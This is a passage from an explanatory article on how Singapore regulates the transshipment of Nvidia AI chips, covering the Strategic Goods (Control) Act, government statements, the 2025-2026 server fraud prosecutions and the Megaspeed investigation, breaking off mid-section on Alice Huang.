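# Singapore Customs and the transshipment of AI chips

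## What Singapore Customs controls, and what it said about Nvidia chips in 2025

Singapore Customs is the government agency that enforces Singapore's customs and trade laws, including controls on strategic goods, which are arms and "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. According to its *Strategic Goods Control Overview*, the agency processes permit applications, audits past shipments, inspects suspicious cargo at the ports and in free trade zones, and works with the Singapore Police Force (SPF) on enforcement. Since early 2025, Singapore Customs and the SPF have been investigating whether AI chips from the US company Nvidia, mostly inside servers, passed through Singapore and Malaysia to China in breach of US export rules. Transshipment, the movement of goods through a country on their way to another, is lawful in itself and a large part of Singapore's trade. The investigation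 concerns possible diversion, which is sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed.

The United States restricts these chips because the hardware that trains commercial AI models can also train military ones. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China wants advanced chips and supercomputers for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the US and its allies. BIS had introduced controls on such chips and on computers containing them in October 2022. These controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on dual-use exports, which also cover re-export. A company in Singapore that sends a restricted Nvidia chip on to China therefore needs a US licence. BIS also keeps the Entity List,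 which names companies that may receive US-controlled items only under licence. US officials make post-shipment verifications, which are visits to check that exported goods are where the buyer declared and are used as declared. The chip limits are a unilateral export control, meaning that the US imposed them without the backing of a multilateral regime or the United Nations.

### What the Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires

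Singapore's own controls are based on the Strategic Goods (Control) Act (SGCA), in force since 1 January 2003. The consolidated text, Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002), covers five kinds of activity. Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) describes the exemptions for two of them.

| Activity | Meaning | What the trader needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
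| Export | Taking goods out of Singapore by land, water or air, except goods in transshipment or transit | A permit for every listed item |
| Transshipment | Unloading goods and putting them on the same or another ship, aircraft or vehicle to leave Singapore, with no consignee in Singapore | A permit for certain listed items; for the others, only in cases such as a long stay in a free trade zone |
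| Transit | Goods stay on board the ship, aircraft or vehicle that brought them | A permit for certain listed items |
| Intangible transfer | Sending controlled technology abroad electronically, or making it accessible from abroad on a computer in Singapore | A permit |
| Brokering | Arranging or negotiating a deal that moves goods from one foreign country to another | Registration with Singapore Customs, for goods on a separate brokering list |

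For transshipment, a "long stay" means more than 45 days in the free trade zone for goods that came by water, or 21 days for goods that came by air. Goods moved from one free trade zone to another also need a permit. Traders must apply at least five working days before loading, and the Director-General of Customs can attach conditions to the permit.

The Act defines "transshipment" more narrowly than news reports, which tend to use the word for any cargo that passes through Singapore. Under the Act, the goods must travel on a through bill of lading or its equivalent, a transport document that runs from a foreign origin to a foreign destination and names no consignee in Singapore. A Singapore company that buys servers, takes delivery and then sends them to Malaysia has imported and exported them, so it cannot use the transshipment exemptions. If a Singapore company arranges a purchase of chips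 that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in a third country, the chips never enter Singapore. Only the brokering provision could apply to that deal, and only if the chips are on the brokering list or the company has reason to connect them with weapons of mass destruction.

That last condition is the Act's catch-all clause. It applies to unlisted goods if the trader knows, has reasonable grounds to suspect, or has been told by an authorised officer that they are meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. A trader who merely had grounds for suspicion has a defence if he made all reasonable inquiries and was satisfied with the answers. The clause can cover any goods, but only if they are meant for these uses. It therefore covers a supercomputer for designing nuclear warheads, but not a cluster for training language models or one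 for conventional military AI. Conventional military AI is much of what worries the US government.

A first conviction for an unlicensed transfer or for illegal brokering carries a fine of up to S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, up to two years in prison, or both. For a repeat offence, the limits rise to S$200,000 or four times the value, and three years in prison. For S$10 million of servers, a first offender could therefore be fined up to S$30 million. Singapore Customs can also settle an offence out of court for no more than S$10,000.

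In a 2023 case under the SGCA, a Singapore company misstated the end user, the party that will actually use the goods. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the company told the Norwegian authorities that a multibeam echosounder, a sonar system for mapping the seabed, was bound for Indonesia. The real customer was in Myanmar, and Norway had already turned that customer down twice. The court fined the company more than S$1.1 million, and two of its staff S$35,000 and S$45,000. The lie to Norway led to the investigation, but the company was convicted of exporting listed goods without a permit, which depended on the sonar's sub-systems being on Singapore's list.

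### Whether the list covers Nvidia's chips and servers

Singapore's list of controlled goods is the Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025, which took effect on 1 December 2025 and which Singapore Customs still named as current in July 2026. Its military part comes from the 2024 munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The rest comes from the European Union's 2024 dual-use list, which combines Wassenaar items with those of the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An item that only the US controls does not reach Singapore's list through these sources.

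So Singapore's list has no entry for AI chips as such. The Malaysian trade ministry (MITI)'s *Directive Unlisted Category AI Chips* (2025) contains two entries that Singapore's list lacks, one for chips above a performance limit and another for any computer that contains them.

Servers can still fall under an older entry for computers, 4A003, which appears in the Singapore, EU and US lists. It covers digital computers whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops. This figure is the sum of the processors' peak speeds in 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, each multiplied by a weight (0.9 for vector processors, 0.3 for others). Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 34 trillion such operations per second, so with the 0.3 weight it scores roughly 10, far below the limit. A server with eight of them scores about 82, above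 the limit. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reports that the identical US threshold applies to systems such as Nvidia's eight-chip DGX H100 and not to individual graphics processors.

On this arithmetic, an eight-chip H100 server needs a strategic goods permit to leave Singapore, but a loose H100 does not. This is not an official ruling. Singapore Customs leaves traders to compare their product with the technical description, and they can apply to the agency for a classification if in doubt. The result was probably the same when the first server cases came to light in early 2025, since Singapore Customs' *Amendments to Strategic Goods (Control) Order (SGCO)* (2025) records no change to the computer category between the 2024 and 2025 lists.

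The threshold is also a poor measure of what the US cares about. It counts 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for simulating physics, whereas AI models run mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A server with little 64-bit hardware could be much better at AI than an H100 machine and still fall below the threshold of 70.

Traders also apply for permits under the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act for goods outside the SGCA, and their declarations must be true. ASEAN Briefing's *Singapore Clarifies Rules on Non-Preferential Origin Declarations* gives the example of a "Made in Singapore" label on goods that a firm has only repackaged there, which may count as a false declaration and lead to penalties or the suspension of permits. The duty applies to loose chips as well as servers. Misstating where a consignment is going can be an offence even if the consignment needed no strategic goods permit.

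### Singapore's position on other countries' controls

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it does punish dishonesty committed in Singapore to evade them. Most of the government's statements about Nvidia chips since 2025 have restated this position.

On 18 February 2025, Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that Singapore currently had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but expected companies to take them into account where they applied to their business (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, 2025). In the same sitting, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, explained that any of some 200 countries could issue its own export measures, and Singapore could not be bound to enforce them all (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister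 for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025). He said a small state does better to uphold rules that many states have agreed on, and to tell Beijing and Washington the same thing. He added that Singapore would not let companies use its reputation to evade controls that applied to them, and would act against deception and false declarations.

The legal tool for the second half is mostly ordinary criminal law. Under the Penal Code, fraud by false representation means deceiving someone with a false statement, and the person deceived can be a supplier who asks who the end user will be. Three men have faced this charge since February 2025 over servers. A trader's liability therefore depends more on what he says than on where the goods go. Someone who shipped unlisted chips from Singapore to China and was truthful with the supplier and Singapore Customs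 would break US law, but would not obviously break any of the Singapore statutes described here. This gap may be small in practice, because a supplier under US jurisdiction should refuse a buyer who says the chips are going to China.

Singapore also helps foreign investigators. Tan told parliament that Singapore Customs worked closely with its US counterparts "to the extent our law permits". Under the SGCA, information that a company hands over under the Act's reporting and inquiry powers is confidential. Without the company's consent, Singapore can give it to a foreign government for a prosecution only if the offence involves strategic goods or weapons of mass destruction, sharing it does not harm Singapore's essential interests, and the foreign authority uses it only for that case. Singapore could therefore share records about an H100 server with the US more easily than records about loose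 H100s.

Jamus Lim, an opposition member of parliament, did not accept that fraud was the right way to frame the issue. He argued that the large sums Nvidia booked in Singapore came from legitimate accounting practice but would still provoke the US. He asked whether facilitating transshipment was, on balance, good for Singapore's foreign policy. Balakrishnan replied that such figures were not unusual for a trading hub whose trade was three times its gross domestic product.

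### The DeepSeek question and Nvidia's billing figures

The sums had drawn public attention because of DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that matched US systems in some respects and that DeepSeek advertised as cheap to build. Gao and Heijmans (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says*, that Trump administration officials had begun to look into whether the company had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. One reason to look at Singapore was that Nvidia's own accounts listed it as one of the company's largest markets.

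The Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI, by November 2026 the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry) answered on 1 February with its *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025). The ministry accepted that Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. It quoted Nvidia's regulatory filing, according to which most of the shipments behind that revenue went elsewhere and shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". Nvidia said that many customers bought through their Singapore entities for products destined for the US and other Western countries. It also said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained restricted products from Singapore. The ministry passed on this view and reported no inquiry of its own into DeepSeek's purchases.

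Tan put a number on "insignificant" two weeks later: physical deliveries to Singapore were less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), he explained that the 22% recorded where customers received the bill, and that global companies commonly centralise billing in a hub. Both percentages refer to the quarter that ended in October 2024, when Nvidia's revenue was about US$35.1 billion. In dollars:

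- billed to Singapore: 22% of US$35.1 billion, or about US$7.7 billion;
- delivered to Singapore: less than 1%, so under about US$350 million.

In the same debate, Lim cited US$91 billion of total revenue and around US$7 billion for Singapore, and concluded that Singapore's share was about 20%. Those two figures give a share of less than 8%. The US$91 billion covers nine months, while the US$7 billion fits the single quarter.

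Nvidia reported that 18% of its revenue in the financial year to January 2025 was billed to Singapore, while shipments there accounted for less than 2%. In August 2025, it said that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue it billed to Singapore was for customers based in the US.

These figures rule out the simplest version of the suspicion, that a fifth of Nvidia's output went to Singapore and then vanished. By subtraction, more than US$7 billion of products in that quarter were billed to Singapore but shipped elsewhere, and neither Nvidia nor the ministry gave a breakdown by country. The statement that "many" customers were buying for Western countries does not cover all of them.

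The under-1% figure is also incomplete, because it covers only products that Nvidia sold. Much of Nvidia's hardware goes first to server makers, which build the chips into machines and sell those under their own names. If such a company bought chips in one country and shipped finished servers to a buyer in Singapore, Nvidia would record a sale to the server maker and no delivery to Singapore. The fraud charges concern this channel. A US server maker can have buyers anywhere, so knowing that Nvidia's customer is based in the US does not show where the chips went. Tan said that even the products delivered directly were "mainly" in use in Singapore, by large companies and the government. That does not account for all of them, and up to US$350 million in three months is not a trivial amount of hardware. None of this is evidence that DeepSeek got chips through Singapore, and billing data could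 not have shown whether it did.

### The circulars of April 2025 and after

On 4 April 2025, weeks after the first fraud charges, Singapore Customs and MTI sent traders Circular 01/2025, the *Joint Advisory* (2025) on export controls for advanced semiconductors and AI technologies. The US had been asking Asian governments to track shipments of advanced chips more closely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Singapore Warns Companies About Using It to Circumvent Other Nations' Chip Export* (2025).

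The circular's wording varies in strength. Companies "must" act transparently and comply with applicable laws, as they already had to. They "should" stay informed about other countries' export controls and take them into account. The two agencies also "encouraged" them to run a compliance programme with checks on customers and end users, to watch for red flags such as abnormal shipping routes, and to take legal advice where necessary. The circular creates no new offence or permit, and sets no penalty for skipping the encouraged steps. It put in writing, for the whole trading community, the position that the two ministers had taken in parliament, which makes it harder for a firm to plead ignorance later. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Issues Advisory on Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and AI Technologies* warns that directors of a company without such compliance processes could still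 be accused of neglecting their duties of skill and care.

The change of 8 April got less attention but probably matters more. It affects how traders fill in the "Country/Region of Final Destination" box on the permit application. The earlier guidance, Singapore Customs' *Circular 06/2021* (2021), told them to use the consignee's address on the commercial invoice. The updated version requires the country where the goods will finally end up. If a Singapore firm invoices a company in Malaysia for servers that the firm knows will go on to China, it must now enter "China" instead of "Malaysia".

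Traders already had a duty to make true declarations, and Singapore Customs changed an advisory, not a statute. Reed Smith nonetheless describes the update as a requirement, and in effect it is one, because it changed which destination counts as the true answer. It also gives investigators a statement of the real destination, which the old rule did not, and they can later compare it with where the goods went. However, a trader whose customer has lied about the destination will still write "Malaysia" in good faith.

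Two later circulars tightened the requirements for other fields on the form. In June 2025 Singapore Customs reminded traders in its *Advisory* (2025) that the country of origin is where goods were wholly obtained or took their final form through substantial transformation. Under Singapore Customs' *Advisory* (2025) of 14 October, Circular 09/2025, traders should also give the brand, model, supplier or manufacturer, and ultimate use of the goods, and should not enter a bare model number as the description. The agency wrote that it wanted better visibility of what flows through Singapore. It referred back to the April circular on AI chips and named misdeclaration as one of the dishonest practices it would act against. If traders follow the circular, AI servers that they could once have described as computer parts should now appear in the agency's records by make and model.

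## The prosecutions over servers sent to Malaysia

The server fraud case began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025, the police and Singapore Customs raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The police were investigating 22 individuals and companies. The next day, prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, who are Singaporean, and Li Ming, a Chinese national. Singapore Customs was also checking for offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act.

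K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, explained the case at a press conference on 3 March (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025). Dell and Super Micro Computer, two US server makers, had supplied servers to companies based in Singapore, and the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. Asked about China and DeepSeek, he said there was some basis for assuming the servers had left Malaysia, but he declined to speculate. He thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips and be subject to US export controls. Singapore had asked the US and Malaysia for information because it could not see what happened beyond its borders.

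Shanmugam also called the case "unrelated" to the speculation about evading US controls. He said that the tip-off had not come from any government and that the US had made no request. No published evidence contradicts this account of how the investigation started. But the subject matter is plainly related, since he offered in the same press conference to support a US investigation if the servers did contain controlled items.

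### From three defendants to eleven

On 6 March 2025, prosecutors named Dell as the supplier in the existing charge against Wei and Woon, and added a second charge over Super Micro. Li, who already faced a fraud charge over Super Micro, was also charged under the Computer Misuse Act for allegedly accessing a bank account to move money for his company, Luxuriate Your Life. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) reported that investigators had seized 42 phones and computers and that prosecutors wanted the men held for eight more days. Li's lawyer objected that the remaining work, on bank statements and with foreign police, did not involve his client. Prosecutors replied that Li might collude with others or contaminate evidence, and the judge granted the extension.

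A week later, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). About US$250 million of this related to Wei and Woon and US$140 million to Li. These sums are the value of the transactions, not the accused's profits or the suppliers' losses. The Star's *Up to S$1mil bail offered to three men charged with fraud* reports that prosecutors believed Wei had received an eight-figure dividend and Woon a seven-figure bonus from a company in the case. The court offered bail of S$1 million to Li, S$800,000 to Wei and S$600,000 to Woon.

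The Malay Mail (2025) reported that prosecutors asked for another eight weeks in June 2025 because the investigation was not far enough along for a pre-trial conference. The police had new documents to review and were seeking responses from parties overseas. The fourth defendant, Jenny Lim, first appeared in court on 2 April 2026. She was the chief financial officer of Aperia International, where Wei was chief executive and Woon was head of sales.

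In July 2026, prosecutors added money-laundering charges and charged the first four companies. In November, they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies. The eleven defendants fall into three groups.

| Companies | Individuals | What prosecutors allege | Charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II), together the Aperia Group | Wei, Lim and Woon | Between November 2023 and February 2025, they falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user | Fraud: eight charges for each individual, and eight shared among the companies. Money laundering: three for Wei, one each for Lim and Woon |
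| Luxuriate Your Life | Li | In November 2023, he falsely told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out, and that he was its employee | Fraud: two charges each for Li and the company. Three other charges for Li |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Shi | Between May 2024 and February 2025, the companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International that they had reason to believe were the proceeds of fraud | Money laundering: 41 charges for Shi, six for Superphi, 35 for NJ Global |

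Most of the detail on the Aperia Group and Luxuriate Your Life comes from the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). In it, the police describe no dealings between Li and Aperia, although both bought from Super Micro. Their account of Li's alleged false statement is also more specific than the one from 2025, when he was accused of claiming that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. A company that openly leases out its servers expects other people to use them. Prosecutors now have to disprove that Luxuriate Your Life meant to keep the machines.

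Li's other charges are for fraudulent trading, helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and abetting the director of another company in neglecting his duties.

News reports disagree about the charges against Shi. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) dates them to 12 November, and *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes them as consenting to fraud by false representation. The Singapore Police Force announced the charges on 13 November in *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). The offence is money laundering, according to the police account relayed in *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (EconoTimes, 2026). Superphi and NJ Global allegedly committed it by acquiring the servers in 41 transactions, and Shi, a director of Superphi and the chief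 operating officer of NJ Global, allegedly consented as a key officer of both.

So prosecutors do not accuse Shi of lying to a server maker. They also need not show that he knew what Aperia had told its suppliers, only that he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from a crime. But the charges against him depend on the Aperia case, because the servers were not the proceeds of fraud if Aperia's statements were not fraudulent. Boult (2026), in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, valued these purchases at more than US$100 million.

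### One purchase, from the supplier to Malaysia

The charge that Lim received in April 2026 is the easiest to follow, because the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) names both the buyer and the branch that sold the servers. Combined with Shanmugam's description of the route, a purchase went roughly like this:

1. Aperia International orders servers from the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V. The US expects sellers of advanced chips to check who their buyers are.
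2. Aperia International allegedly tells Dell that it will be the end user.
3. Dell supplies the servers, which arrive in Singapore.
4. Somebody else gets them. In the transactions behind Shi's charges, the recipients were Superphi and NJ Global, although the police have not linked those 917 servers to Dell in particular.
5. The servers go to Malaysia.
6. They stay in Malaysia or go somewhere else. Shanmugam did not know which in March 2025, and none of the later charges depends on the answer.

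The alleged crime is the statement in step 2. Everything afterwards matters mainly as evidence that the statement was false. If Aperia International sold the servers on to another company, it was not their end user, and would not have been even if the servers had never left Singapore. The March 2025 charge sheets, as quoted in techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, word the promise slightly differently. They allege that the men falsely represented that the goods would not pass to anyone except the authorised recipient. A resale would break that promise too.

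According to this account, Dell, Super Micro and Asus were deceived. Prosecutors have not accused any of them of wrongdoing in this case.

Shanmugam had suggested a different victim, Singapore's own agencies. Asked who had been lied to, he said that customs-related documents might have misstated the servers' destination, in which case the agencies would have been defrauded. Police announcements up to November 2026 include no such charge. One possible reason is that the permit guidance in force until April 2025 relied on the address on the invoice, so "Malaysia" could have been the correct entry even for servers bound elsewhere. This is an inference from the dates, and the authorities have not given it as their reason.

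### Why the charge is fraud

Breaking a US export rule is not in itself an offence in Singapore, so prosecutors used section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers fraud connected with contracts for goods and services. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023), the section took effect on 28 July 2023, about three months before the earliest statements in the case.

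Parliament did not write section 424B with chips in mind. The ministry's example was the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that bankers manipulated by submitting false figures. The older offence of cheating would have required prosecutors to identify someone who had relied on the false figures and lost money as a result, which was hard in that case. Under section 424B, they must show that the accused made a false representation fraudulently or dishonestly, but not that it deceived anyone. Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence to Deal with Technologically Enabled and Complex Fraudulent* (2023) notes that the statement need not have been material either. Shanmugam told reporters that fraud means making false statements to induce someone to do what he otherwise would not have done, which is a stricter test than the section sets.

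This suits the server cases well. Prosecutors do not have to prove that:

- the servers contained Nvidia chips, or any chips that the US controls;
- anyone needed a US licence to send them on;
- the servers reached China, or even left Malaysia;
- Dell, Super Micro or Asus believed what the buyers told them.

Much of the evidence on the first three points is abroad, and foreign help has been patchy. In 2025, Singapore sought information about Super Micro, but it had received only limited help by November 2026, as Koh (2026) reported in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*. Emails and order forms exchanged with a supplier's Singapore branch should be easier to get than records from a warehouse in Malaysia.

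Dishonesty is probably the hardest part to prove. The ministry wrote that the section is aimed at schemes in which someone intended a wrongful gain or loss, not at genuine business mistakes or contractual disputes. If the suppliers received the full price, they may not have lost anything. Prosecutors will presumably argue that the gain was getting hardware the suppliers would not have sold if told the truth. The US rules, and perhaps China, could then come up at trial as the reason for lying, even though neither is an element of the offence.

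The meaning of "end user" is also open to argument. A cloud company that buys servers and rents out computing time on them could sincerely consider itself the end user, no matter who runs programs on them. One of the Aperia companies has "Cloud Services" in its name. But this would be a poor answer to the allegation about Shi's companies, because a company that resells 917 servers in 41 transactions is not renting out computing time on them. A buyer could also say that it meant to keep the servers but later changed its mind. That might be believable for one order, but it is harder to believe of a buyer that keeps reselling servers for about nine months while buying more.

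Because prosecutors charged the defendants with fraud, a court could convict all of them without deciding where any of the servers ended up, which is the main question for the United States.

Judging by the police announcements, prosecutors have so far brought no charges under the trade laws that Singapore Customs enforces, although its officers took part in the raids. Those laws include the SGCA, the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, and the agency was looking into the last two when the case began. The July 2026 statement lists offences under the Penal Code, the confiscation-of-benefits law (which covers money laundering), the insolvency law, the Computer Misuse Act and the Companies Act. The charges against Shi and his companies are under the confiscation law.

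It is not clear why prosecutors charged fraud and not an offence under the SGCA. A server with eight H100s probably needed a permit to leave Singapore, so an SGCA charge was conceivable. The exporter may have had a permit, or the servers may have been below the threshold for needing one. Prosecutors may also have preferred the heavier offence, because fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, whereas a first offender under the SGCA faces at most two.

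### Assets, sentences and the defence

The police have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale or other disposal of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. Wei allegedly put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards buying the house in 2024. Prosecutors say that he received another S$3.2 million in criminal proceeds in his personal accounts, and that Lim and Woon received about S$1 million each.

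For Wei alone, this adds up to roughly S$41 million, about an eighth of the US$250 million (some S$333 million) in transactions that prosecutors attributed to him and Woon in March 2025. The comparison is rough because the later charges also cover Asus, but an eighth would be a very large personal return on reselling servers.

The maximum sentences for individuals, per charge, are:

| Offence | Prison | Fine |
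| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud by false representation | 20 years | No limit stated |
| Money laundering | 10 years | S$500,000 |
| Fraudulent trading | 7 years | S$15,000 |
| Unauthorised computer access | 2 years | S$5,000 |
| Abetting a director's breach of duty | 12 months | S$5,000 |

A court can impose prison, a fine or both, except for the last offence, for which it can impose prison or a fine but not both. Companies can only be fined. The maximum fine for Superphi and NJ Global on each count is S$1 million or twice the value of the alleged benefits, whichever is greater.

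Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) quotes their lawyers as saying that their clients were cooperating fully "so that the regulatory flux is taken into consideration", and that the transactions had required compliance with the rules of several jurisdictions. The US kept changing its chip rules, and widened them in October 2023, just before the first alleged statements. The changes could easily have confused a trader about where a given server was allowed to go, but it is harder to see how they would lead a company to misstate who was going to use it. The defence lawyers might still use the argument to contest the allegation of dishonesty, if they can show that the forms and definitions themselves kept changing.

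Lim, Woon and Li had not entered pleas when the July charges came, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). The court set pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies for 14 August 2026. The November reports on Shi mention no trial or verdict for the earlier defendants. Shi, Superphi and NJ Global are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

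## Megaspeed: two investigations of one company

Megaspeed International is a cloud computing company incorporated in Singapore and a large buyer of Nvidia chips. The US government is investigating whether it diverted chips to China, and Singapore is investigating whether anyone made false declarations there about servers. Neither country had announced charges against the company by late November 2026. Most of the publicity dates from that autumn, when reports emerged of an alleged affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang (Wong, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). US officials suspect she was a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies.

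### What Megaspeed bought and where it went

Megaspeed bought more than US$4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to press reports cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). That is about twelve times the US$390 million of transactions that prosecutors cited in the server fraud case in March 2025. Neither government has published a total for the purchases in its statements on Megaspeed.

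It is unclear which two years the figure covers. Evertiq wrote "the past two years" in November 2026, but Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. If both dates are right and Megaspeed had no other source, it spent the money in about seven months, at more than US$600 million a month. Alternatively, it may have kept buying from server makers or resellers, since Nvidia's decision did not apply to them. The simplest explanation is that the two years ended well before the article appeared.

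Nvidia probably did not deliver all this hardware to Singapore. The purchases averaged US$600 million a quarter over two years, but Nvidia's deliveries to all of Singapore were under US$350 million in the quarter to October 2024. Unless deliveries rose sharply afterwards, much of the hardware must have gone straight to other countries or reached Megaspeed inside other companies' servers.

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) gives the fullest official account of the route. Companies under investigation bought physical servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without the servers entering the Singapore market. The police are investigating whether the servers then went on from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. The ministry did not name the buyers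 of these servers. It also did not say whether the servers passed through Singapore as transshipment, as the SGCA defines it, or as an import followed by an export, which have different permit rules.

### The two official accounts

The ministry published its statement on 12 November 2026. Five days later, the Department of Justice (2026) posted the US account, a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

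| Date | US account | Singapore's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity | Singapore does not yet know of any US interest |
| February 2025 | Not mentioned | The SPF and Singapore Customs begin investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, on their own initiative |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Not mentioned |
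| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singaporean officers check the company on site and interview Alice Huang, its chief executive | On 24 June, BIS makes a voluntary post-shipment verification. The police interview Alice Huang the same day and impound her passport |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | From 7 July, Singapore asks for US help in getting information from Supermicro |
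| February 2026 | Not mentioned | The police find insufficient evidence against Alice Huang, warn her and let her leave |
| November 2026 | The investigation continues | Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue |

Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed appears to be the one that led to the Aperia charges. It began in the same month, and the ministry cites Shanmugam's March 2025 press conference on the Aperia case when it describes how the Megaspeed investigation started. Singapore Customs helped open the investigation, but the ministry attributes the later steps to the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers, which handles prosecutions.

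The accounts differ most over the June 2025 visit. The US departments call it an "enforcement action" that their agents carried out "in conjunction with" Singaporean officers. The ministry calls it a voluntary check by BIS and treats the police interview as part of Singapore's own case. Both governments had reasons for their wording. The US departments were answering press reports that Commerce had let the matter drop, and Singapore does not want to be seen enforcing US export controls.

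According to the ministry, the check was also how Singapore first learned of US interest in Megaspeed. If Singapore's officers took part, they presumably had some notice, so the ministry may be counting the arrangements for the visit as part of the check. Even so, for about four months both governments were investigating Megaspeed without Singapore knowing about the US investigation. US officials had at least some reason to make contact earlier, because Shanmugam had said publicly in March that Singapore was asking the US about servers sent to Malaysia.

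Press accounts differ on why Commerce's inquiry stopped. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relayed a New York Times report that the department stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to federal prosecutors. The joint statement fits the second account better because it says the Justice Department took over the criminal case after the check. Both accounts could be true, though, since the lawyer could have complained to Commerce before prosecutors asked it to pause its inquiry. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not specify which reports or mention Nvidia's lawyer.

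### What the June 2025 check could establish

Inspectors on a post-shipment verification can confirm that goods are where the buyer declared by counting machines and comparing serial numbers with the seller's records. They cannot tell that a server is missing unless they know the company bought it, which is probably why Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records a month before the visit.

The check was voluntary because US agents have no power of their own to search premises in Singapore. They need the company's consent and the Singapore government's tolerance. That consent is not entirely free, because a company that refuses risks losing its US suppliers.

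Neither government has published the result. The ministry wrote only that the check took place "at Megaspeed". If that meant an office in Singapore, the visit would reveal little about servers in Malaysia.

Megaspeed replied that it had cooperated with US inspections and took export control laws seriously. It had also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count, matched against everything the company ever bought, would be better evidence than a single visit. However, Megaspeed is paying the law firm, and the count will help outsiders only if the company publishes it or gives it to investigators. The count also would not show who uses the processors over the internet. A Chinese customer can rent computing time in a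 Malaysian data centre without any chip moving. Such rentals are one subject of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the licence rule of 16 November.

### Why Singapore let Alice Huang go

The police investigated Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, because she was Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson and one of the people who controlled it. They did not investigate her for espionage. Because she lived abroad, they held her passport for eight months under section 112 of the Criminal Procedure Code to make sure she stayed available.

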